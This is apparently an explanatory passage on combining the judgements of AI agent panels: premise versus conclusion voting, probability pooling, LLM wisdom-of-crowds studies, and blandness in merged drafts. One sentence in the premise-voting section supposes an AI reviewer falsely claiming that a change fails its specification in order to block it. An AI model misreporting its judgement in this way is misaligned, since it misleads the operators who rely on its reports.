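In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures for questions with a correct answer. The paper is a short version of their *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006). Suppose three independent reviewers are each right about each premise with probability 0.7, and a reviewer's error on one premise does not make an error on the other more likely.

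If the change is sound, premise voting must get both premises right. A majority is right about one premise 78.4% of the time, and about both 0.784 × 0.784 = 61.5% of the time. In conclusion voting, each reviewer approves the sound change only if it is right about both premises, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. A majority of three such reviewers approves it 48.5% of the time. The same method gives the other figures:

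| The change | Premise voting is right | Conclusion voting is right |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both requirements | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Meets only one | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Meets neither | 95.3% | 97.7% |

Premise voting approves more changes of every kind. With three reviewers, the procedures give different results only when one reviewer approves and the other two object for different reasons, as in the opening table. Such votes occur 13.0% of the time if the change is sound and 5.6% if it has one fault, a ratio of 2.33.

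If sound changes and changes with one fault are equally common, conclusion voting is therefore better only when merging a faulty change does more than 2.33 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. That could easily be true of software that handles payments, but not of an experimental prototype. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, show that for three voters this threshold is p / (1 − p), where p is each reviewer's competence, so it would be nine for a competence of 0.9. They also prove that if the two errors matter equally, premise voting is better for every odd panel of three or more. Their comparison measures false approvals using changes with exactly one fault, which are the hardest faulty changes to reject.

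The choice also depends on how common sound changes are. Suppose half of all changes meet their specification and, independently, half are secure. A quarter of changes are then sound, and the procedures are almost equally accurate, at 80.7% for premise voting and 80.9% for conclusion voting. After the votes in the opening table, each premise is 70% likely to be true, but the chance that both are true is only 49%. Premise voting still merges the change because it counts each premise as certain. Bovens and Rabinowicz likewise find that conclusion voting does better when the panel is small, its members are less competent and the conclusion is rarely true.

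The advantage of premise voting grows with panel size. With nine reviewers, it approves a sound change about 81% of the time, compared with 48% for conclusion voting. Adding reviewers does not help conclusion voting here, because each one approves a sound change only 49% of the time. That figure rises above 50% only when competence exceeds √0.5, or about 0.707. Alabert and Farré note that if both premises are true, a large panel of agents below this threshold almost always produces the paradox, while a large panel of agents above it almost never does.

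*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) extends such results to agents with different tendencies and to other logical connections. Depending on the conditions, the paradox may be impossible, become rarer as the panel grows, or remain common at any size. For example, it remains common if each reviewer tosses a separate coin for each premise. A large panel then accepts both premises about a quarter of the time, but nearly always rejects the conclusion.

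All these accuracy figures assume that reviewers make independent errors. That is doubtful for AI reviewers, since Kohli found that nine model judges were worth only about two independent votes. Runs that always give the same answers never produce the paradox or a voting cycle, even when they all miss the same security hole.

### Right for the wrong reasons

A panel can reject a faulty change and still be wrong about the fault. Suppose the change meets its specification but is insecure. Under premise voting, the panel rejects it in 83.1% of cases but judges both premises correctly in only 61.5%. In another 16.9%, the panel finds the security hole but also wrongly reports that the change fails its specification. In a further 4.7%, it makes that mistake and misses the hole, so the developer may fix the wrong thing and leave the hole open.

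Under conclusion voting, a majority of reviewers is right about both premises only 48.5% of the time. Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that premise voting is always at least as good by this standard, because if most reviewers are right about both premises, most must be right about each. Conclusion voting rejects more faulty changes because some reviewers reject them for mistaken reasons. This matters if a developer will act on the reasons or a person will check them, but it may not matter if the panel only has to block bad changes.

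Premise voting also has a weakness. Dividing a criterion into smaller ones can change the result, even if no reviewer changes its judgement. Suppose one reviewer finds a flaw that lets attackers run commands, another finds an exposed password and the third finds neither. If the panel votes on whether the change is secure, the change fails by two to one. If it votes on each flaw separately, it rejects both reports by two to one and the change passes. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe the same problem for longer chains of reasoning.

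Premise voting also gives agents an incentive to misreport. A reviewer that wants to block an insecure change can improve its chances by falsely claiming that the change also fails its specification. Voting on the conclusion alone removes this incentive.

### Medians and averages that don't fit together

Combining numerical estimates can produce the same kind of contradiction. In Dietrich and List's example, three experts forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its gross domestic product (GDP). They all accept that GDP equals the other two figures multiplied together.

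| | Output per worker | Workers | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | €116,000 | 25 million | €2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | €87,000 | 39 million | €3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,756 billion |
| Median | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,900 billion |
| Average | €103,000 | 30 million | €3,016 billion |

The median output per worker multiplied by the median number of workers is €2,756 billion, but the median GDP forecast is €2,900 billion. The first two medians are expert 3's figures, while the median GDP is expert 1's. The averages don't match either. Their product is €3,090 billion, but the average GDP forecast is €3,016 billion, which is lower because the experts who expect higher output per worker also expect fewer workers. If the constraint were a sum, such as a total cost equal to labour plus materials, the averages would satisfy it, but the medians might not.

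Dietrich and List prove an impossibility theorem for problems in which three or more variables constrain one another in this way. No rule can accept all consistent estimates, always return a consistent result and decide each variable separately, while also treating all agents equally, being neutral between two competing sets of estimates, and keeping the same result when another agent changes its estimates to match that result. Averaging violates the last condition. If half the agents say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15, but it rises when an agent changes its answer from 10 to 15.

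The premise-based remedy is to take the median output per worker and the median number of workers, then multiply them to get a GDP of €2,756 billion. The result depends on which variables serve as premises. If they are GDP and the number of workers, output per worker is about €111,500 instead of €106,000. Dietrich and List warn that in complex systems such as the economy or the climate, there may be no clear way to decide which variables to use as premises.

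The medians are consistent with one another if the experts can be ordered so that each one's estimates are at least as high as the previous one's on every variable. With an odd number of experts, each median is then the middle expert's estimate. Contradictions also become rarer as a panel grows if its members are independent and each has a less than even chance of overestimating any given variable and a less than even chance of underestimating it. The medians then converge on the true values, which are consistent.

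### Where AI panels may contradict themselves

Many AI panels return linked claims, even if their operators don't think of them that way. For example, judges often mark work against a rubric, a list of criteria that leads to an overall mark. Tillmann describes a system that takes majority votes on some tasks and averages scores on tasks that call for a number. A panel that used both methods on one essay could contradict itself. If the pass mark is 5 and three judges give 4, 4 and 10, the average of 6 is a pass but the majority verdict is a fail.

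Fact-checking is another case. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) describes a method in which a model checks each statement in an answer against source material and scores the answer by the share of statements it confirms. Suppose three agents check an answer with three statements, and each finds a different one unsupported. Each agent scores the answer at 67%, but a majority vote on each statement confirms all three, which raises the score to 100%.

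A synthesis that follows the majority view in each paragraph can also combine incompatible claims. Suppose three agents forecast a market and agree that the price will rise if demand grows and supply does not, and will otherwise stay the same. One expects both demand and supply to grow, another expects neither to grow, and the third expects only demand to grow. The majority views are that demand will grow, supply will not, and the price will stay the same. No agent made this forecast, and it contradicts the rule they all accept. A model that writes the synthesis might notice the contradiction and change one of the claims.

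No one seems to have published a test of how often panels of language models produce the doctrinal paradox. Data on human groups are scarce too, partly because many such decisions, like those in the courts, are confidential, as Liu and Xia point out. The operator of an AI panel could ask every agent for its premises and its conclusion on cases with known answers, count the contradictions, and compare the accuracy of the procedures. As with rankings, the operator should first check that each agent's own answers are consistent.

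## Combining probabilities and numerical estimates

Suppose two AI agents estimate the chance that a shipment will arrive late. Both start at 50%. One reads the supplier's delivery records, the other reads about a strike at the port, and each raises its estimate to 80%. The average of their forecasts is 80%, but their combined evidence supports about 94%.

The calculation uses *odds*, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Going from 50% to 80% raises the odds from 1 to 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so each agent's evidence multiplied the odds by four. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, given whether the shipment is late, together they multiply the odds by 16, which gives a probability of 16/17, or about 94%.

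If both agents had read the same delivery records, the second forecast would add nothing and 80% would be right. In an intermediate case, both agents read a weather report that justifies 70% by itself (odds of 2.33), and each then finds something different that raises its forecast to 80%. Multiplying their odds counts the weather report twice, so one has to divide by 2.33, which gives 4 × 4 / 2.33 = 6.86, or 87%. The agents report 80% in all three cases, so one can't tell from the forecasts alone whether the right answer is 80%, 87% or 94%.

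### Linear pooling, logarithmic pooling and extremizing

The *linear pool* is a weighted average of the agents' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) take an equally weighted average of the probabilities that three models give to each option of a multiple-choice question. Unlike a vote, the average distinguishes an agent that is 60% sure from one that is 99% sure. Giving more weight to the more confident agents made little difference to the results.

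The *logarithmic pool* averages the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to multiplying the odds themselves. For a yes-or-no question:

odds = odds₁^w₁ × odds₂^w₂ × … × oddsₙ^wₙ

If the weights add up to 1, the result is an average (the geometric mean) of the odds, so two forecasts of 80% give 80%. If every agent has a weight of 1, the formula multiplies the odds together, as in the shipment example.

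*Extremizing* takes a pooled forecast and pushes it away from the middle by raising its odds to a power a greater than 1:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)^a

For the two agents at 80%, a power of 2 gives 94%. A power of about 1.39 gives 87%, the correct answer when they shared the weather report. The table compares three methods on three sets of forecasts.

| Forecasts | Linear average | Geometric mean of odds | Odds multiplied in full |
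|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 90%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 58% | 61% | 90% |
| 80%, 80%, 0.1% | 53% | 20% | 1.6% |

The second row is the earlier example of dilution, in which only one of five agents had read the relevant file. Full multiplication keeps that agent's 90%, because the other agents' odds of 1 leave the product unchanged. But if all five had read the file and four found it inconclusive, 90% would be far too confident.

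The third row shows that when forecasts are multiplied, one agent's extreme forecast can outweigh everyone else's. A forecast of exactly 0% makes the product zero whatever the other forecasts are. An operator who pools odds should therefore limit individual forecasts to a range such as 1% to 99%.

Both full multiplication and extremizing also take 50% as the agents' starting point. Suppose that only a third of similar events happen, so two agents start at 33% (odds of ½), and separate evidence takes each to 50%. Each piece of evidence doubled the odds, so together they raise the odds to 2, or 67%. Extremizing would leave the agents' average at 50%. The general formula for separate evidence is:

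combined odds = starting odds × (odds₁ / starting odds) × … × (oddsₙ / starting odds)

### Why an average of good forecasts is underconfident

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events that it gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of differing calibrated forecasts is never calibrated.

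For example, suppose half of all shipments are late, and two agents each see a separate clue that points the right way 80% of the time. Each agent says 80% or 20%, and each is calibrated. Their average is not:

| Forecasts | How often this occurs | Average | Share of shipments that are late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 34% | 80% | 94% |
| One 80%, one 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Both 20% | 34% | 20% | 6% |

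The general argument is short. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let q be the average of the forecasts p₁ and p₂, with weights w and 1 − w. For any calibrated forecast p, the mean of Y · p equals the mean of p². Some algebra then gives:

mean of (Y − q) · q = w(1 − w) · mean of (p₁ − p₂)²

If q were calibrated, the left side would be zero. But the right side is positive whenever the two agents sometimes disagree, and it grows with their disagreement. Events therefore tend to happen more often than the average forecast when that average is high, and less often when it is low. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* describes the same tendency and proposes dropping the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging the rest.

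The theorem assumes calibrated members, and averaging can work better when they are overconfident. If the two agents had each said 94% or 6% based on the same clues, their average would be correct, at 94% or 6% when they agree and 50% when they don't. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) show in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that linear pooling tends to make forecasts of quantities more spread out, which helps explain why it works well for forecasters whose ranges are too narrow.

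They also point out that the ideal is to combine the information behind the forecasts instead of the forecasts themselves. Human experts can seldom do this, because they have too much data, must keep some of it confidential or can't explain the basis for their opinions. It is easier with AI agents that search for evidence, because an operator can give all the documents they found to a fresh agent and ask it for a forecast. This won't capture what the agents learned in training, which none of them can list.

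### Extremizing when agents share their training

Extremizing assumes that the agents have some separate evidence, but language models learn from much of the same text and may find the same news articles when they search. If ten runs of one model all give 80%, multiplying their odds gives a probability above 99.999%, even though the ten runs may contain no more evidence than one. Using different models makes the problem less extreme, but they also make many of the same errors on multiple-choice questions.

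Overconfidence can lower a panel's score more than underconfidence. A common way to score a forecast is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Compared with forecasting the right probability, a panel loses an average of 11.5 points per question if it forecasts 94% when 80% is right, and 8.1 points if it forecasts 80% when 94% is right.

The safest way to choose the power is to test several values on past questions with known outcomes. If events that the panel put at 80% happened 87% of the time, some extremizing would have helped. If they happened 70% of the time, the panel was overconfident and a power below 1 would have been better. The operator has to repeat the test after adding agents or changing their sources, because both alter how much evidence the agents share. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems, surveyed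 the systems' developers in spring 2026. Its *FutureEval spring results* list extremizing among the points on which the developers disagree.

### How averaging reduces errors in quantities

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton published about 800 guesses of an ox's weight from an agricultural fair. The median was 1,207 pounds and the true weight 1,198. For an average, a simple identity shows where such accuracy comes from:

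(average − truth)² = mean of (estimate − truth)² − mean of (estimate − average)²

The first term on the right is the square of the typical individual error, and the second is the spread of the estimates. The true value in the table is 100.

| Estimates | Average | Mean squared individual error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 110, 125 | 105 | 375 | 350 | 25 |
| 104, 105, 106 | 105 | 25.7 | 0.7 | 25 |
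| 129, 130, 131 | 130 | 900.7 | 0.7 | 900 |

The first group does as well as the second because its large errors mostly cancel. By this measure, the error of a group's average is never larger than the average error of its members, though it can be larger than the best member's error. More spread doesn't help by itself, since a wild guess usually increases individual error too. Close agreement doesn't show accuracy either. The second and third groups have the same spread, but one is off by 5 and the other by 30.

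The identity also holds for probabilities if the outcome is coded as 1 or 0. The linear pool is therefore a safe choice, even though its forecasts are underconfident. In the example with two clues, each agent's mean squared error is 0.160, the average forecast's is 0.131, and the correctly combined forecast's is 0.118.

Whether to use an average or a median depends on the kind of quantity. Dietrich and List note that a few guesses of zero or a million pounds would not have moved Galton's median but would have badly distorted an average. An average also depends on the choice of scale, as when letter grades are converted to numbers, and this matters a great deal when estimates differ by factors of ten. The ordinary average of $100 billion and $1,000 billion is $550 billion, while averaging their logarithms and converting back gives about $316 billion.

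### Reruns of one model and mixtures of models

Combining estimates from repeated runs of one model can cancel its random errors, but not a tendency to guess too high or too low. Different models may have opposite tendencies, which combining their estimates can partly cancel.

*Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (Brenne and Meske, 2026) compared the two approaches using 960 prompts. The prompts asked for eight quantities that models could not simply look up. Five were rough estimates, such as the cost of rebuilding the New York subway, and three were figures for unnamed companies, which the models had to project from earlier data. Each of three models answered every question 30 times, and a separate mixture combined ten answers from each model. The table gives the error of each 30-answer average as a percentage of the reference answer.

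| Quantity | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly income worldwide | 14.3 | 20.4 | 5.8 | 13.0 |
| Cost of rebuilding the subway | 126.3 | 403.1 | 40.7 | 72.1 |
| Restaurant spending per person | 13.0 | 6.1 | 29.5 | 6.0 |
| Petrol used in a car's lifetime | 38.5 | 13.1 | 85.8 | 41.7 |
| Blood units donated per day | 9.4 | 1.1 | 54.8 | 15.8 |
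| Google's share price | 15.0 | 17.7 | 13.8 | 11.0 |
| Amazon's share price | 15.9 | 25.5 | 22.5 | 15.0 |
| Disney+ subscribers | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Averaging a model's answers across reruns usually reduced the error a little. GPT-5's error on blood donations fell from 20.1% for a typical single answer to 9.4% for the average. But averaging didn't reduce Claude's error on Amazon's share price, because all 30 answers were too low and their errors couldn't cancel out.

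The mixture had the lowest error on three of the eight quantities. Its largest gain was on the subway question, where the error fell from 109.5% for a typical answer to 72.1%, though Claude's reruns alone did much better. No single model was best on every quantity, and the mixture beat at least two of the three models on five, so it is a reasonable choice for somebody who doesn't know which model to trust. Eight questions are too few to show much more, and some of the reference answers, including the one for rebuilding the subway, are themselves estimates.

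The models were overconfident as well. Brenne and Meske asked for ranges that would contain the truth 90% of the time. Averaged over the eight quantities, the ranges contained the reference answer 74% of the time for GPT-5, 66% for Claude and 54% for Gemini. When the ends of the ranges were averaged within the mixture, the resulting ranges contained the reference answer for all eight quantities, compared with five or six for reruns of a single model.

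In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to estimate people's weight, objects' weight and product prices from 100 photographs of each kind. On the two weight tasks, each model answered 75 times per image at varying levels of randomness, and also with randomness turned off. Pooling each model's varied answers did not significantly improve accuracy, but taking the median across the three models did improve it. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third guessed too high, so the median was closer than any single model's estimate.

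Each model answered the price task only once, so there are no reruns to compare with. Giving the models the product's name as well as its photograph nearly halved the average error of their median price estimate, from 88% to 45%.

Talebirad and colleagues report that the median of three models' answers beat 68% of individual answers. Part of this advantage comes from the measure itself. On the price task, the median was bound to rank at least as well as the average individual answer, because the middle of three estimates can never be the furthest from the truth. Individual models sometimes had lower errors than the median, but none was consistently best.

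### AI forecasters and teams of bots

In 2024 Schoenegger and colleagues compared the combined forecasts of twelve models with those of 925 people on 31 yes-or-no questions. As Talebirad and colleagues summarise it, the study found no statistically significant difference. With 31 questions, it could have detected only a large difference. The study also found that averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better than showing the models the human median.

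In larger tests, the best human forecasters continued to outperform AI for some time. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives mean squared errors from October 2025 of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, by July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The top system, from Cassi AI, pools several models' forecasts and has another model analyse their reasoning before it produces the final figure. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

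Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had demonstrably beaten that price, so a system could score well by staying close to it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also disputes the claim of parity, partly because an AI system anchored to market prices will follow the market's overreactions to news. Shared prices also affect pooling, because multiplying the odds of ten agents that all start from one market price counts that price ten times.

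Metaculus ranks AI forecasting systems, or bots, on one set of questions and then scores a team of the ten best against ten professional forecasters on another set. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability, so zero means equal accuracy. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26, which is not a statistically significant difference from zero.

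Individual professionals still have an edge over the bots. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. In the spring tournament, the professionals could read one another's forecasts and comments, so they had already shared some of their information and combining their forecasts afterwards would add less. This may be why the bot team came closer to the professional team than individual bots came to individual professionals.

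In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus used the median of the team's forecasts. The gain is small, and uncertain because there were only 99 questions, but the comparison is fair because Metaculus had picked the top bot on other questions. Larger teams did worse as they added weaker bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, meaning it gave the actual outcomes about 11% less probability than the professionals did.

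A single bot in these tournaments often combines several forecasts. Metaculus's own bots generally forecast each question five times and aggregate the results. The best open-source bot of the spring season takes the median of forecasts from several leading models. Its developer included Grok because Grok's forecasts correlate less with those of the other models.

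## Combining written work and the pull towards bland output

An operator can average a panel's probabilities but not its slogans or stories. Someone has to pick one draft or write a new one from all of them. Both methods can favour text that resembles what most models would have written, though for different reasons.

### Picking the draft most like the others

A program can choose a draft without a judge by calculating how similar each draft is to the rest and keeping the one with the highest average similarity. Machine translation researchers call this *minimum Bayes risk decoding*. It treats the other drafts as guesses at the ideal text, so the draft closest to them on average should have the smallest expected error. If the program counts two drafts as similar only when they are identical, the method becomes a plurality vote.

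For longer texts, a program usually turns each draft into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares two embeddings by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated.

Suppose a panel writes ten openings for a speech. Four are near-copies of one another, with a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.3. The average similarity to the other nine drafts is:

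near-copy: (3 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.3) / 9 = 0.5

original: (9 × 0.3) / 9 = 0.3

A near-copy wins, even if every listener would have preferred one of the six originals.

A draft can also win by being moderately similar to two different groups of drafts. Suppose five advertisements for a car are about its price, five are about its safety, and one mentions both but has no clear message. Advertisements on the same theme have a similarity of 0.8, those on different themes have 0.2, and the mixed one has 0.6 with all the others. The mixed advertisement wins because its average similarity is 0.6, while each of the others averages 0.48.

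### Averages, majorities and vetoes

Judges add information about quality, but the winner still depends on how the operator combines their scores. Suppose five judges all give draft A 7 out of 10, while draft B gets 10, 10, 9, 3 and 2. Draft A has the higher mean, 7 to 6.8, but draft B has the higher median, 9 to 7.

| Rule | Draft A | Draft B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 7 | 6.8 | A |
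| Median score | 7 | 9 | B |
| Number of judges who prefer it | 2 | 3 | B |
| Number of scores of 9 or more | 0 | 3 | B |
| Lowest score | 7 | 2 | A |
| Veto for any score below 4 | Accepted | Rejected | A |

Draft A might be a competent press release and draft B a joke that two of the five judges find tasteless. Draft A has the higher average score, although three of the judges prefer B.

A majority vote doesn't always help the bolder draft, though. If B's scores were 10, 10, 6, 6 and 6, B would win on the average with 7.6 but lose a majority vote, because three judges would prefer A. An average reflects how strongly judges feel, so a few enthusiasts can make a draft win and a few opponents can make it lose, while a majority vote counts only which draft each judge prefers.

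Vetoes favour bland work the most, and the effect grows with the size of the panel. Suppose each judge independently has a 10% chance of objecting to an unusual draft and a 1% chance of objecting to a conventional one. With five judges who each have a veto, the unusual draft survives 59% of the time and the conventional one 95%. With twenty judges, the figures are 12% and 82%. If rejecting a draft required a majority of the five judges, the unusual draft would survive more than 99% of the time.

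Some panels give every agent a veto without calling it one. This happens when a discussion continues until no agent objects to a draft, or when a writer has to revise until every reviewer is satisfied. Each round of revision removes something that a reviewer disliked.

### Syntheses that keep only what the drafts share

A model that writes a synthesis can lose unusual material even if no one objected to it. Suppose three agents each write a report with ten points. Six points appear in all three reports, and each report has four of its own, for 18 different points in total. A synthesis that keeps only the six shared points drops the other 12 and contains fewer points than any of the original reports.

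The loss can be greater with creative work. Suppose three agents propose campaigns for a bakery: a party at four in the morning when the ovens open, a poem printed on every bag, and a contest between the baker and local grandmothers. The proposals share only the fact that the bakery sells bread, which was already in the brief.

A synthesis could instead keep all 18 points, but some of the 12 that only one agent made may be false. For a factual report, it seems better to list the shared points first and then the others, each labelled with the agent that made it, as Microsoft's Council feature does in its summaries. A reader can then check the claims that only one agent made. For a creative brief, picking one idea and developing it avoids the problem.

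### Why models favour typical text in the first place

Drafts may already be typical before anyone combines them. Developers first train a *base model* to predict text, then usually train it further on people's choices between pairs of responses. Zhang and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that these choices contain a *typicality bias*. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises their finding, people tend to prefer the response to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both are equally correct.

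A little algebra shows how this could narrow a model's output. The usual training method rewards responses that people prefer but penalises the model for moving away from the base model, with a penalty of strength β. The best policy under this method gives each response a probability proportional to:

base probability × exp(reward / β)

If the reward is the response's quality plus a typicality bonus of α × log(base probability), this becomes:

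(base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality / β)

The power is greater than 1, so likely responses become even more likely. Suppose three slogans are equally good and the base model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is twice β, the power is 3 and the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%. Collecting more choices wouldn't change this, because the choices themselves are biased.

Training doesn't always reduce variety, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that the output of models trained on example texts can be less or more varied than those texts, depending on the model and the dataset.

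### AI judges of creative work

If an AI judge has learned the same preference, it will favour typical drafts whatever rule the operator uses. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared such a judge with human readers. They collected 100 short stories posted by people on a Reddit forum and 100 written by five recent models. The 115 readers gave 441 sets of ratings, scoring each story from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, and Llama 3.3 70B rated the same stories. Neither the readers nor the model knew who had written them. The table gives average scores for five of the qualities.

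| Quality | People's score, human stories | People's score, AI stories | AI judge's score, human stories | AI judge's score, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

The judge gave AI stories higher scores on all eleven qualities. The people's ratings showed a clear difference on only two, authenticity and elaboration, both in favour of the AI stories. The judge gave every AI story full marks for creativity and five other qualities, so it would have been useless for choosing among them. It also tended to score stories with more predictable wording higher, even for originality.

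On the human stories, the judge's scores for surprise had almost no correlation with people's (0.01). But each story had only about two human ratings, and two readers may disagree about what is surprising, so even a perfect judge would have had a modest correlation. Most readers were native Italian speakers, and Gemini had translated the human stories into Italian for those who wanted it. The translation may have made the two groups of stories seem more alike. A different judge might also have scored the stories differently.

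In another study, AI judges preferred the human work. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had models score 150 film plots by people and 150 by models. The human plots averaged 2.69 out of 5 and the AI plots 2.02. But the judges scored research papers that a leading conference had accepted almost the same as similar ones it had rejected (2.84 and 2.85). They also gave the same verdict across three repeated runs only 40% of the time.

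Advertising professionals don't agree closely with AI judges either. For Bhat, Browne and Bingemann's *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), 678 professionals made 11,012 blind comparisons of ideas that 16 models had written for 100 brands. Three AI judges then ranked the models, and their rankings correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the professionals'. This is partly because the professionals, as a group, only slightly preferred some models to others. Their favourite would beat their least favourite only about 61% of the time.

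### How alike different models' answers are

The best-known evidence that models give similar answers comes from a study that did not combine the answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The requests came from real users' conversations and included tasks such as writing a motto or a product description. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

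These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same request would normally be. Jiang and colleagues give only the similarity of randomly paired responses, between 0.1 and 0.2, and acknowledge that this is not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in the original data and found that two answers to the same request typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests. The models do repeat themselves, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

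This also affects choosing drafts by similarity. If two different ideas can score above 0.7, a draft's average similarity depends partly on its length, format and tone. A poem among nine paragraphs might be rejected because it is a poem.

The most famous example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers seemed to form two groups, one about a river and one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues used a model to label 2,150 of those answers, which came from 43 models. The river appeared in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%, with the rest spread over many other images. The river also appeared in 80.5% of new answers from 15 more recent models. Of the twelve topics they tried, time produced some of the least varied answers.

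Neither group compared the models with people, who have likened time to a river since ancient times. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting answers from people online but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Whether combining drafts makes them blander

Combining the work of similar models by vote may make it blander, although similarity alone does not mean that it will. Suppose 90% of single answers compare time to a river. Picking one answer at random gives a different image 10% of the time. Picking the most common image among eleven answers gives the river well over 99% of the time, which removes nearly all the remaining variety.

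Experiments on groups are less clear. The largest is Chen, Tong and colleagues' *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which analyses over 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics in machine learning and related fields. In each session, several agents, usually all DeepSeek-V3, discussed a topic and then produced one proposal. The researchers ran 50 sessions per topic for each type of group and measured variety with the *Vendi score*:

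Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ · log λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between proposals, divided by the number of proposals. The score is the effective number of different proposals. Fifty identical proposals score 1, and fifty completely unrelated ones score 50.

Chen and colleagues report that variety per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47 as groups grew from three agents to seven, but total variety rose slightly, from 3.09 to 3.32. The per-agent figure is the total divided by the number of agents, so total variety would have had to more than double to keep it steady. There was no reason to expect that, because a group of seven still writes only one proposal per session. The result is evidence that extra agents add little variety, but not that they reduce it.

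The type of group made more difference. Groups of agents in the role of first-year doctoral students had the highest Vendi score, 8.08 over all the topics, and groups of experts from different fields had the lowest, 4.65. The students' proposals had the lowest score for overall quality, 7.88 out of 10, and the experts' had the highest, 8.50. The students' proposals were also rated less novel than the experts' (6.48 against 8.02) but more workable (7.95 against 6.42). A set of proposals can therefore be varied without any one of them being especially new. DeepSeek-V3 itself was the judge, and people checked only the measurements of variety, so a bias towards typical proposals could have affected the quality scores.

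Chen and colleagues attribute the low variety to authority within the group. In about 61% of the sessions with a leader, agents opened their turns with phrases of agreement such as "Building on", and in fewer than 1% they opened with disagreement. In one session, the leader assigned brain imaging and its limitations, and the final proposal combined brain imaging with the other themes of the first round. Yet groups with a leader had the second-highest Vendi score of the five types, 6.93. In a later test that kept the pattern of conversation the same, agents in the role of senior researchers wrote more varied proposals than those in the role of students, with scores of 3.13 and 2.24 within topics. The effect of authority is therefore uncertain.

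These comparisons are between different ways of working together, and every session ended in a combined proposal, so we can't tell from them what would have happened if the operator had kept the agents' separate ideas.

*LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) did compare groups with a single agent, using 100 prompts for science-fiction stories of about 300 words. It measured how far each story was from the nearest passage in a collection of 1,003 classic science-fiction books. When a small Llama model wrote the stories, the average distance was 0.345 for a single agent, 0.424 after debate and 0.435 after discussion. By this measure, groups wrote less conventional stories. But a story unlike classic science fiction can still be what most language models would write, so the result doesn't show whether the stories were bland.

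The evidence that models resemble one another is much stronger than the evidence that combining their drafts makes the result blander. None of these studies applied several rules to the same set of drafts and asked readers to compare the drafts each rule chose. An operator could run this test cheaply by generating a dozen drafts for each of fifty past briefs and including a randomly chosen draft as a comparison.

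### When the typical draft is the better one

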